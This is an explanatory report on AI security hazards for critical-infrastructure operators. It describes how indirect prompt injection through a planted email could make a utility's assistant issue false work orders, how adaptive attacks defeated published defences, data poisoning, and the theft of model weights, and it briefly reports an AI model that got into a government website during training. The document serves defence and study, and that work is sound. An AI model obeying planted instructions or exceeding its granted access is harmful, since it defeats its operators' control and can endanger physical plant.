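# Prompt injection, model-weight theft and insecure AI integrations in critical-infrastructure security frameworks

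## What the security frameworks ask for, and what changes when an AI model is added

Critical infrastructure means the assets and services whose failure would seriously harm a society. Australia's Department of Home Affairs (2025), in *Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review highlights changing risk landscape*, gives energy, water, food, healthcare, transport, finance and communications as examples. The companies and public bodies that run these services use published frameworks to plan their security and demonstrate it to regulators and customers. The best-known frameworks date from before operators began connecting AI models to their email, records and work systems. Those connections bring four hazards: prompt injection, in which text hijacks a model; theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it up; tampering with a model before it reaches the operator; and insecure links between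 the model and the rest of the organisation.

### Office systems and physical equipment

Engineers and security staff distinguish information technology (IT), the computers that handle email, billing and staff records, from operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves, circuit breakers and railway signals. An IT failure leaks data or stops office work, while an OT failure can make a tank overflow or cut off a town's water. OT is also harder to keep up to date because operators run the same controllers for many years and cannot restart them whenever a supplier issues a fix.

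An attack on French supermarkets on the night of 11 October 2026 shows what tampering with OT can do. According to *SOCI Act And Cyber Security* (2026), a briefing from the Australian law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, attackers took control of refrigeration controllers in hundreds of shops and kept the equipment defrosting for about six hours, while temperatures climbed towards 50°C. The attack ruined food, set some units on fire and cost tens of millions of euros. The manufacturer, Danfoss, said most of the affected units were old models that no longer received security updates. AI plays no part in the law firm's account, and nobody has confirmed how the attackers got in.

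Attackers can use office systems to reach physical ones. The *Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review* (2025), from Australia's Critical Infrastructure Security Centre, points to Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western governments link to China, which established itself on IT networks so that it could later move to operational technology (OT). The review adds that many older OT systems were not built to withstand present-day attacks. An AI tool on an office network can therefore affect a plant's security even if it is not directly connected to the plant's equipment.

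### Three kinds of framework

Version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2024, lists outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each outcome describes a result, such as the organisation having an inventory of its software, and the operator decides how to achieve it. The framework is therefore easy to apply to new technology, but an operator can accept every outcome and still not know what to do about an AI model. NIST began to fill this gap in December 2025.

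ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard, sets out a process for managing risk, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation follows it. The organisation decides which parts of its business the process covers, assesses the risks to its information, selects controls (individual technical or organisational safeguards), and explains why it left out any controls on a reference list. It then reviews the results and corrects what went wrong. Certification depends on the organisation's own risk assessment, so an organisation whose assessors never considered prompt injection may well pass its audit.

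The Australian Signals Directorate (the government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency) prescribes eight technical measures in its Essential Eight. Organisations are to allow only approved programs to run, patch applications, patch operating systems, restrict macros in Microsoft Office, harden programs such as web browsers, limit administrator privileges, require more than a password at log-in, and keep backups. An assessor can check each measure against a maturity scale. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Security* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that the Directorate launched a new framework, ASD Essentials, in October 2026.

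In Australia, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires certain operators to keep a critical infrastructure risk management program (CIRMP) that covers cyber and other hazards, whichever security framework they choose. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre's factsheet *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025) says operators have broad discretion in how they do this and encourages them to consult frameworks specific to AI. Rules that the government announced in June 2026 go further by listing the use of AI among the cyber risks that operators must manage, as Gliddon (2026) reports in *Australian government issues new critical infrastructure rules*.

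### A water utility buys an assistant

Suppose a water utility buys an AI assistant for its maintenance office. The assistant is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which the developer set by training it on large amounts of text. A computer needs the weights and some fairly ordinary software to run the model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

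When a maintenance planner types a request, called the prompt, the software around the model combines it with the utility's standing instructions, the earlier part of the conversation, and any documents the software has fetched. All of this text is the context, and the model processes it together when it produces an answer.

The utility's assistant has three integrations, which are connections that let an AI system read data from another system or act in it. The assistant reads emails that contractors send to the maintenance office, queries plant records (repair histories, drawings and sensor logs), and can create work orders, the instructions that send a crew to a site. It counts as an AI agent because the model chooses and carries out actions through software tools.

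This normally works well. A contractor emails that a pump seal is leaking and proposes to replace it on Tuesday. The assistant looks up the pump, finds the part number and the last repair, and creates a work order. On Tuesday a crew closes a valve to isolate the pump and changes the seal. The assistant has no connection to the utility's OT, but the crew closed the valve because of text that a model produced from an email sent from outside the company.

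### The four hazards

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. It is indirect when the attacker places the text in material that the model reads while working. At the utility, an attacker could email the maintenance office, and the assistant processing the email might create a false work order or include plant records in a reply to the wrong person.

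Theft of model weights is a form of exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data or weights out of an organisation. The thief can run the model without the owner's restrictions and study it for weaknesses at leisure. Most utilities rent access to a model hosted by a supplier, so the weights would be stolen from the supplier. But a utility that trains a model on its own plant records holds valuable weights itself, and the Centre's factsheet warns that attackers may re-engineer a model and extract data from it.

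In a supply-chain compromise, an attack comes through a supplier's model, data, software or service. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre describes one route, data poisoning. An outsider manipulates training data, or gives false corrections to a model that learns from feedback, so that the model gives wrong or biased answers. A poisoned assistant might handle every routine request correctly but misjudge one type of alarm.

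Insecure integrations give an AI system more access than its task needs, or let it pass on data without regard to who is asking. This can do harm even without hostile text. For example, a temporary worker could ask the assistant about a pumping station and receive the alarm code because the assistant's account can open every file. The access an integration grants also limits the damage a hijacked or tampered model can do.

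### Attacks on AI systems and attacks with AI

All four hazards are attacks on AI systems or weaknesses in them, whereas much government guidance of 2026 is about attackers who use AI against ordinary computers. The Centre's factsheet lists personalised phishing emails, help with writing malware, and drones as attacks using AI, and poisoned data, poisoned models and break-ins to the machines that host them as attacks on AI. It has a separate heading, unreliable AI, for failures that involve no attacker. ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026) reports that Nick Andersen, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, similarly divides the field into securing AI models, using AI in cyber defence, and understanding governance and data risks.

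The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If criminals use AI to find software flaws faster, operators need to patch faster, but patching does little about an email that misleads an approved assistant.

The Australian Signals Directorate issued more than 4,400 warnings of malicious activity in its latest reporting year, 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). It responded to more than 1,500 incidents, according to HSF Kramer. The press reported these figures next to strong statements about AI, but the figures cover all malicious activity and don't show how often attackers used AI or attacked an AI system.

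Some incidents are hard to classify. *Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia* (Mills, 2026) refers to a state-sponsored group that manipulated Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. If the group then used the agent to attack other targets, the operation was both an attack on an AI system and an attack using one. Mills also describes an OpenAI model that got into an Australian government website during training in June 2026, although no attacker had prompted it to. That incident belongs with unreliable AI, but the website's owner would still see an intrusion.

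### What the Australian risk reviews report

The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre publishes an annual review of the risks facing Australian operators. The second edition, from 2024, described AI as a tool attackers use to produce adaptable malware and tailored deception, judging from Capital Brief's *AI-driven malware poses rising threat to Australia’s critical infrastructure*. The third edition, from November 2025, also treats operators' own use of AI as a source of risk. It lists "AI implementation risk" as one of five cyber and information risks, and the Centre expects malicious actors to move quickly to exploit weaknesses in systems that incorporate AI.

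The Centre ranked risks by plausibility, which stands for likelihood, and by damage, which stands for the worst-case consequences across sectors. AI implementation risk is in neither top-five list. Cyber risk through third parties ranks first for plausibility. An extreme-impact cyber incident ranks first for damage, followed by the risk from links between IT, OT and internet-connected devices. The rankings reflect the Centre's own structured qualitative judgement, not frequencies, and the Centre advises operators to assess their own assets in detail.

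The rankings also do not show that AI is a minor risk, because part of the risk from AI falls under two categories that the Centre placed near the top. The utility's assistant is a third-party service, and it connects systems that used to be separate. The Centre mentions new AI-based tools when it explains why digital infrastructure has become so interconnected.

The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre reports that about half of surveyed Australians said they had uploaded sensitive company data, such as client data or financial records, to publicly accessible AI tools. It attributes the figure to a global research study but does not name the study or give the sample size or question wording. The figure is a fair reason to train employees, but it is weak evidence about conditions in a control room because the respondents were reporting on themselves and were not specifically staff of infrastructure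 operators.

In its outlook, the Centre warns that agentic AI in operations, and in the services that supply them, may have unexpected and disruptive results, especially where several agents interact. It adds that a small disturbance could cascade if a tool makes a decision that no trained operator would make. The Centre cites no incidents to support this forecast. It also reported that Australia had not yet experienced a malicious cyber incident that caused catastrophic disruption to critical services.

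The most detailed account of the fourth edition, published in 2026, is a short article by Mills, which should be read with some caution. According to Mills, the Centre used to describe AI as an emerging technology risk but now calls it a "dominant threat multiplier", because AI tools give unskilled attackers techniques that once took money and expertise. This again concerns attackers' use of AI. More relevant to operators, Mills reports that the Centre now counts the governance of AI tools as part of personnel security, on a level with physical access controls. The Directorate's figures in the article agree with those published elsewhere, but two other details are less reliable. The 2025 label for operators' own use of AI was "AI implementation risk", so the change in wording may partly reflect a shift in subject from operators' use of AI to attackers' use. Mills also presents the reporting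 of AI threats as a new duty from October 2026, but in its June 2025 factsheet the Centre had already told operators that the law required them to report significant cyber incidents "including those by or involving AI".

### Where older controls lose their grip

Many established controls check whether a program is on the approved list, whether an account has permission, or whether a machine has been patched. At the water utility, an attacker who has taken over a contractor's mailbox could get past all of these checks by sending the maintenance office a normal-looking email with a planted instruction. The assistant would then create a work order that takes a healthy pump out of service.

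The mail filter checks for malicious attachments and links and finds none. The list of approved programs does not block the assistant, because the utility approved it. The log-in check does not stop the attacker, who never logs in to the utility's systems. The work-order system receives a request from an account with permission to make it, and the log shows an ordinary entry. Each of these safeguards works as designed, but a crew is still sent to shut down the wrong pump. Patching offers no quick fix, because there may be no faulty line of code for the supplier to replace.

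An ordinary email program displays a message without carrying out the sentences in it. A language model takes in the utility's instructions and the contractor's message as text in the same context, and wording in the message can change what the model does next. The permissions belong to the assistant's account, but anyone who can get text in front of the model has partial control over what that account does.

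Operators know how to protect files with encryption, restricted access and monitoring of outgoing traffic. Model weights are harder to protect because the machines that run the model need them in usable form all day, and a thief who copies them gets the full result of an expensive training process. An organisation can reset its passwords after a password database is stolen, but it has no equivalent step for a stolen model. An asset register that lists laptops, servers and databases may also have no entry for a model that an engineer downloaded last month.

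The controls that transfer best are those that operators already apply to people. For contractors, the Critical Infrastructure Security Centre recommends background checks, least privilege (only the access that a task needs), and regular logging and auditing of their activity. Least privilege also suits the assistant, because if it can only draft work orders and a planner must release them, a planner who reads the false order can stop it. The Centre's advice on AI in the factsheet is similar. It recommends keeping a human in charge of decisions that AI informs, not relying on AI output for critical systems, and recording the system's inputs and outputs so that staff can recognise unusual behaviour.

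Background checks have no good counterpart for an AI model. A utility can test the assistant on a thousand emails and still not know how it will respond to one that an attacker has written to manipulate it. Human approval also becomes less reliable with repetition. A planner who releases fifty sound work orders a day has little reason to read the next one closely, and the Centre warns that without proper oversight, critical errors may go undetected.

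## Since 2022: prompt injection and why it resists a fix

A water utility's AI assistant can treat a contractor's email as an order because the model receives the email in the same context as the utility's standing instructions and has no separate channel for text it must obey.

### How the texts become one sequence

Suppose a planner asks the assistant to deal with the morning's emails from contractors. The software starts the sequence with the standing instructions, which the planner never sees, and a list of the tools the model may use, then adds the planner's request. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a number, because the model works on numbers.

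The model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the calculation again, building the reply one token at a time. When the reply is a tool request, such as a command to fetch new mail, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the sequence. The contractor's email is then in the same sequence as the utility's instructions, and every later calculation uses both. If the email's wording makes a work order a likely continuation, the model generates one and the software carries it out.

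Suppliers' software does put special markers around the operator's instructions, the user's request and the fetched text, and suppliers train the model to give the operator's instructions more weight than text in a document. But the markers are just more tokens in the sequence, and the preference is a tendency the model learned from examples. A language model has no equivalent of the operating system check that keeps a protected file closed however the request is worded, so the right wording in an email can outweigh the utility's instructions.

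### Direct and indirect injection

The planted email is an indirect injection, which an innocent user triggers with an ordinary request. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the assistant. For example, a customer might get a utility's billing chatbot to reveal its standing instructions.

A utility can limit direct injection by controlling who can open the chat window, but indirect injection is open to anyone who can email the utility, edit a web page the assistant visits, or supply a manual that ends up in the document store.

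The software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, would abandon a translation task if the passage to be translated contained an order to do something else. The model followed the planted order even when Goodside warned it in advance that the passage might contain tricks. Willison traced the problem to the way developers built programs on GPT-3, which was to add the user's text to the end of their own instructions and send everything to the model together.

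Three days later a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. Twitter users soon got it to reveal its instructions and post threats against the president. The start-up suffered little beyond embarrassment, because the bot could only post replies.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. Developers had begun to connect models to search engines, email and other programs, and the researchers studied what someone with no access to the model could do through those connections. They attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. In one case they put instructions on a web page in text invisible to human visitors. When a user opened the page with the Bing Chat sidebar on, the instructions affected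 the model.

They also grouped the ways planted text can reach a model. An attacker can leave it in a public place for a search to retrieve, email it to an assistant that reads the inbox, or trick users into pasting it. A short first instruction can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, and text in an image can get past a filter that reads only words. The consequences they list include data theft, fraud, false document summaries and loss of service. An email assistant that can read and send messages could also spread the planted text to other people, as a computer worm does.

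Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks with individual examples and did not measure how often they worked. Their results showed that the attacks were possible, which was new in early 2023, but operators cannot use them to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. The researchers also noticed that an attacker may only need to state a goal, since the model can work out the steps. More capable models could make this easier for the attacker. Breaches through commercial assistants connected to company data followed from 2025 onward.

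### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to many databases. A careless programmer builds a command by joining fixed SQL to whatever a visitor typed into a form, such as a name. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database may run it, letting the visitor read or delete records.

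Programmers have a good remedy for SQL injection, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database parses the command before it processes the text, so it stores or searches for the text but never runs it.

Willison hoped that suppliers of language models would similarly offer one slot for instructions and another for data. OpenAI's service already accepted an instruction and an input separately for one of its models, but the model still received them as one sequence, and text in the input could take control. Four days after he named the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought that separate slots would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible"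 to build with the existing type of model.

On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a fix like the parameterised query. That fix enforces a distinction between commands and data that databases make by design. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no built-in distinction to enforce. He concludes that prompt injection may well never be completely fixed.

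David C suggests a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that an outsider with low privileges tricks into acting for them. At the utility, the assistant is the deputy, because it can create work orders and the person who wrote the email cannot. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy by making it check who it is acting for. He calls language models "inherently confusable" because the sequence gives them no dependable record of who wrote what. Developers should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what those attacks can do.

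He hedges his position because it is a judgement about today's models, not a proof. OpenAI conceded in the same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The SQL comparison does hold historically. David C recalls that attackers had known about SQL injection since the 1990s, that attacks peaked around 2010, when websites everywhere depended on databases, and that safer habits became the default only after a decade of breaches. He fears a repeat as companies build language models into most of their software.

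### A test of twelve published defences

Developers have tried to stop prompt injection by filtering out planted text, teaching the model to rank instructions, and designing the surrounding software so that planted text cannot determine the system's actions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, provides the best evidence on filters and ranking.

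Developers usually test a defence against a fixed set of old attacks, and a defence can learn to stop those without being able to stop new ones. A real attacker studies the defence and changes the attack. The researchers therefore attacked 12 published defences adaptively, using the result of each attempt to plan the next.

Their automated attacks all run in a loop: a program proposes text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and revises the most promising candidates. In the search version, a second language model writes the revisions. In the version that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), the attacking model's own weights change in response to the scores. The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked 40 test set-ups.

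Two of the defences guard only against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden material out of a model for themselves. Most of the others were attacked on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks in which an agent handles things such as email, messages and files.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
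| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the fetched text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

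Far fewer attacks had succeeded in the fixed tests. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and the developers of MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. The people in the contest defeated every set-up. On a selected group of set-ups where the researchers compared the contestants with the search program, the program succeeded in 69% of cases and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

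The researchers gave their attackers help that a stranger emailing a water utility would lack. The search program received the detector's confidence score after each try and had unlimited computing time. Nasr and colleagues defend this as normal practice in security, where engineers assume that the attacker knows the system. The percentages measure how well a defence holds up against a determined, well-equipped attacker, and they do not predict how many ordinary phishing emails would work. But inside knowledge is not essential, since the search reached 76% against MELON without it.

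### Filters and classifiers

A filter is usually a small model that reads the incoming text and labels it safe or suspicious before the main model gets it. Operators like filters because they can buy one and put it in front of any assistant without changing the assistant.

The crudest filters look for known phrases. David C warns against relying on them, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Trained classifiers cope better with rewording, but like any model they make mistakes, and someone who can test many inputs will find one that gets through. The planted text also doesn't have to look hostile. Many of the successful texts in the adaptive study presented the attacker's aim as a routine step in the user's own task. Out of context, such a text resembles an ordinary message from a colleague, and a filter strict enough to catch it would also block a lot of legitimate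 mail.

Strict filters can keep an agent from finishing legitimate work. PromptGuard removes every document it flags, including any information the agent needed from it. Under one attack on a small model, the agent behind PromptGuard finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). At the utility, an attacker who could get a contractor's emails flagged would delay repairs without taking control of the assistant.

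In tests by Nasr and colleagues, attacks got past several filters used in combination. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because they are cheap to install and stop careless attackers. Filters can also be applied to a model's actions. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses one classifier on incoming text and offers another that blocks dangerous-looking actions. An attacker then has to find text that passes the first check and still leads to an action that looks harmless.

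### Training the model to rank instructions

Some developers try to train the model itself to give the operator's instructions priority over instructions in fetched text. They show it successful attacks and reward it for continuing with the user's task.

Training a model to ignore injected instructions works well against attacks that resemble the training examples. StruQ, one of the defences in the adaptive study, teaches a model to ignore instructions in the part of the input reserved for data. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat it in every case the researchers tried, mostly with text that imitated the operator's own instructions. The researchers attribute this to training on a fixed set of attacks, which teaches the model to resist only similar ones. They expect better results from generating new attacks against the model throughout training, an approach that had worked earlier for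 image-recognition systems.

More training examples do not necessarily help either. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with attack methods that were new to them. In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 difficult tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 against the other copy.

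Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. But the larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the tool that generated it found a few tricks that worked and reworded them thousands of times. So a customer can learn little from a supplier's claim to have trained on thousands of attacks without knowing how many different techniques they include.

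The same researchers built a system called PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The hardened model finished slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% against 61.86%).

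### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

The remaining approach is to assume that an attacker may sometimes control the model's output, and to use ordinary software to limit the consequences. David C considers this the most important kind of protection. He names *Defeating prompt injections by design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on it. In April 2023, Willison had proposed dividing the work between two models.

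CaMeL, the system described by Debenedetti and colleagues, also uses two models. Suppose the planner asks the assistant to book the repair that a contractor proposed by email this morning. The first model sees the planner's request but not the email, and writes a short program to fetch the email, find the pump number and the date, look up the pump and create a work order. The second model reads the email but has no tools, and can only return the pump number and the date. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool request against the operator's rules. It can refuse, for instance, to send plant records to an address taken from an email.

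An order hidden in the email may still corrupt the second model's answer, but it cannot add steps because the list is already fixed. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so trying 500 different wordings of the order won't get around it.

*FIDES*, a Microsoft system that PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes briefly, uses information-flow control to similar effect. In such systems, each piece of data carries labels wherever it goes, and software checks them before permitting an action.

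*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, states the general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper offers several patterns for building agents on this principle, with the acknowledged limitation that such agents can no longer do arbitrary tasks. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer meaningful guarantees while they depend on the present kind of language model.

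David C passes on a simpler rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A contractor cannot create work orders in the utility's system, so an assistant that has just read a contractor's email should not be able to either, though it could still draft one.

These designs leave two gaps. First, they don't suit some useful requests where the steps depend on the email, such as when the planner wants the assistant to read it and do whatever it reasonably calls for. Second, the email can supply false values. If it names the wrong pump, CaMeL will copy the wrong number into the work order, because the plan told it to extract a pump number. A dishonest email could have misled a human planner too, and the remedy is still to have someone check the proposed work against the plant's own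 records.

Evaluating a design of this kind therefore requires checking whether the rules cover every tool, whether the software enforces them without mistakes, and how much useful work the agent can still do, whereas a filter is evaluated by how often attacks get through.

### Success rates in 2026

The leading models' measured resistance to prompt injection improved a lot between late 2025 and autumn 2026. The most detailed figures come from system cards, the test reports that developers publish with new models. The developers took these measurements themselves, although outside bodies helped build some of the tests.

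In a test of Claude Opus 4.5 by the security company Gray Swan, at least one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Competing models had attack success rates as high as 92%. VentureBeat reports that results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, depended heavily on the setting. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, at least one attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Anthropic's added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

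Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, includes results from a newer benchmark. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. It has 28 scenarios in which planted text tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments. Its 1,130 attacks came from a public contest, and the selection favoured those that worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable OpenAI model in the comparison.

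Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some, so this difference does not obviously favour Anthropic. But the attacks were fixed, and the adaptive study found such tests misleading. The system card cites that study as a reason to run adaptive tests as well.

In one of these, an automated attacker from Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each of 40 programming scenarios. With both models using extended reasoning, it succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5, compared with 7.03% against Opus 4.8. It broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once against Opus 5. When Anthropic switched on its filter for incoming text, the attacker succeeded in 0.18% of attempts and broke 4 scenarios. The attacker had practised on earlier models but not on Opus 5, so one that had practised on Opus 5 might do better. Anthropic had also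 not yet set up its usual contest in which people attack the newest model for a reward, and people were stronger attackers than automated methods in the adaptive study.

The most encouraging result is for web browsing. Without safeguards, professional attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.70% of attempts. With the strongest safeguards, which combine the filter on incoming text and the check on outgoing actions, they failed in all 129 scenarios. The test allowed ten attempts per scenario, and attackers outside the laboratory can keep going, so The Decoder's headline that Anthropic may have solved the problem for browsers is too hopeful for an operator to rely on.

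The card also gives a reason not to assume that one model's result applies to another. In the same browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, but Mythos 5 was more resistant when operating a computer through its screen.

Anthropic's newer models fit the same pattern. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (22 September 2026) reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from October, largely matched the company's leading models against adaptive attackers but did worse on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly where it worked through a graphical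 interface. An operator who picks a smaller model to save money should check the figures for that model on the kind of task it will do.

### Five hundred attempts

PYMNTS reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time in Anthropic's tests, and describes this as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. Even at that rate, 10,000 attacks would produce about 100 successes.

If each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, it fails with probability 0.99. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the probability that two in a row fail is 0.99 × 0.99, and the probability that 500 in a row fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times. The probability of at least one success is what remains:

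1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993, or about 99.3%.

The attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts, and 500 attempts produce five successes on average. Five hundred emails cost almost nothing to send, and a busy maintenance office could receive them over a few months without anyone finding the volume unusual.

The utility may ask an auditor to certify the filter as a control against prompt injection. Auditors are used to controls that work the same way each time. A firewall rule that blocks a connection on the first attempt will also block it on the 500th, so the auditor can read the rule, test it once or twice and sign off. A filter that fails 1% of the time may stop nearly every casual attacker and still be close to worthless against one who keeps trying.

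The auditor could ask for a better filter but would struggle to verify it. To keep the chance of a successful injection in 500 attempts below 1%, each attempt would have to succeed no more than about once in 50,000 times. Showing that with 95% confidence would take roughly 150,000 test attempts without a success. The browser test of Opus 5 involved 1,290 attempts, ten in each of 129 scenarios. If those attempts were independent, even zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 0.23%, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is about 69%.

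### Where the independence assumption fails

Real attempts are not independent, and published figures show how far off the formula can be. The table compares the measured success rate after several attempts with the rate expected from the single-attempt rate if the attempts were independent.

| Model and source | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
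| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The measured values are lower every time, probably because the single-attempt rate averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose an assistant does 100 kinds of task, and attacks always work on one of them and never on the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who makes 500 attempts on one of the 99 safe tasks will fail every time.

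Opus 5's computer-use results come close to this extreme. The automated attacker made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios and succeeded about 15 times (0.54%), always in the same scenario. If every attempt had independently had the average chance of success, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one success.

A low average success rate can hide a task where attacks succeed far more often, and an attacker who can try different tasks will look for it. In the scenario where the attack succeeded, about one attempt in 13 worked. The auditor should therefore ask for results by task, especially for tasks like those the utility's assistant will do.

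Other departures from independence favour the attacker. The formula assumes that the 500th attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but an adaptive attacker learns from each failure. The 1% chance of success may also rise sharply once the attacker finds a wording that works, since the same wording will often work again. Anthropic points out that a single text planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. If 50 utilities rent the same assistant, their chances of a breach are correlated, and a text that works at one may work at the others on the same day.

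Detection gives the operator an advantage because attackers usually have to refine their text on the target. David C advises operators to log tool requests and respond to the ones that fail, because these may reveal an attack early. Anthropic also notes that real attackers seldom know the exact set-up they face and risk discovery with each attempt. If the utility quarantines a sender after one flagged message, an attacker needs many mailboxes to make 500 attempts. The operator's advantage shrinks if the attacker can rehearse elsewhere, for example on a subscription to the same commercial assistant.

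### What an auditor can certify

David C tells customers to beware of any product sold with the claim that it can stop prompt injection, and an auditor has good reason to refuse a certificate worded that way. The auditor can check narrower claims, first by listing the tools that the assistant's account can use, then by confirming that software outside the model blocks the dangerous ones whenever the assistant has read text from outside. The auditor can also inspect the logs, send a test message and see whether staff respond to a failed tool request.

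Test results for the filter and the model belong in the file as evidence about the remaining risk. They are of little use without the model version, the kind of task, the number of attempts, and a note of whether the attackers could adapt. They also go out of date when the supplier changes the model. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 cut the attack success rate in the programming test more than tenfold, and another change could raise it even if the utility altered nothing.

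A named person at the utility then has to accept the remaining risk. If an assistant only drafts work orders for a planner to release, the worst likely result of a successful malicious email is a bad draft, and a manager may reasonably accept a few of those a year. If the assistant releases the orders itself, David C suggests judging the impact as if the attacker had direct access to the same tools. If the utility could not tolerate that impact, he doubts that the job is a good use for a language model. The case against using one is strongest where the tools can affect physical equipment.

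## Since 2023: theft and copying of model weights

If an assistant follows malicious instructions planted in an email, the utility using it can remove the assistant's tools or switch to another model. A developer has no comparable remedy when its model's weights are stolen, because the thief can run the copy on their own computers without connecting to the developer's.

### What the file contains

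A weights file contains very large tables of numbers. Its size is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes up. A model with 500 billion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each takes up a terabyte. At the same precision, a small model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap USB stick.

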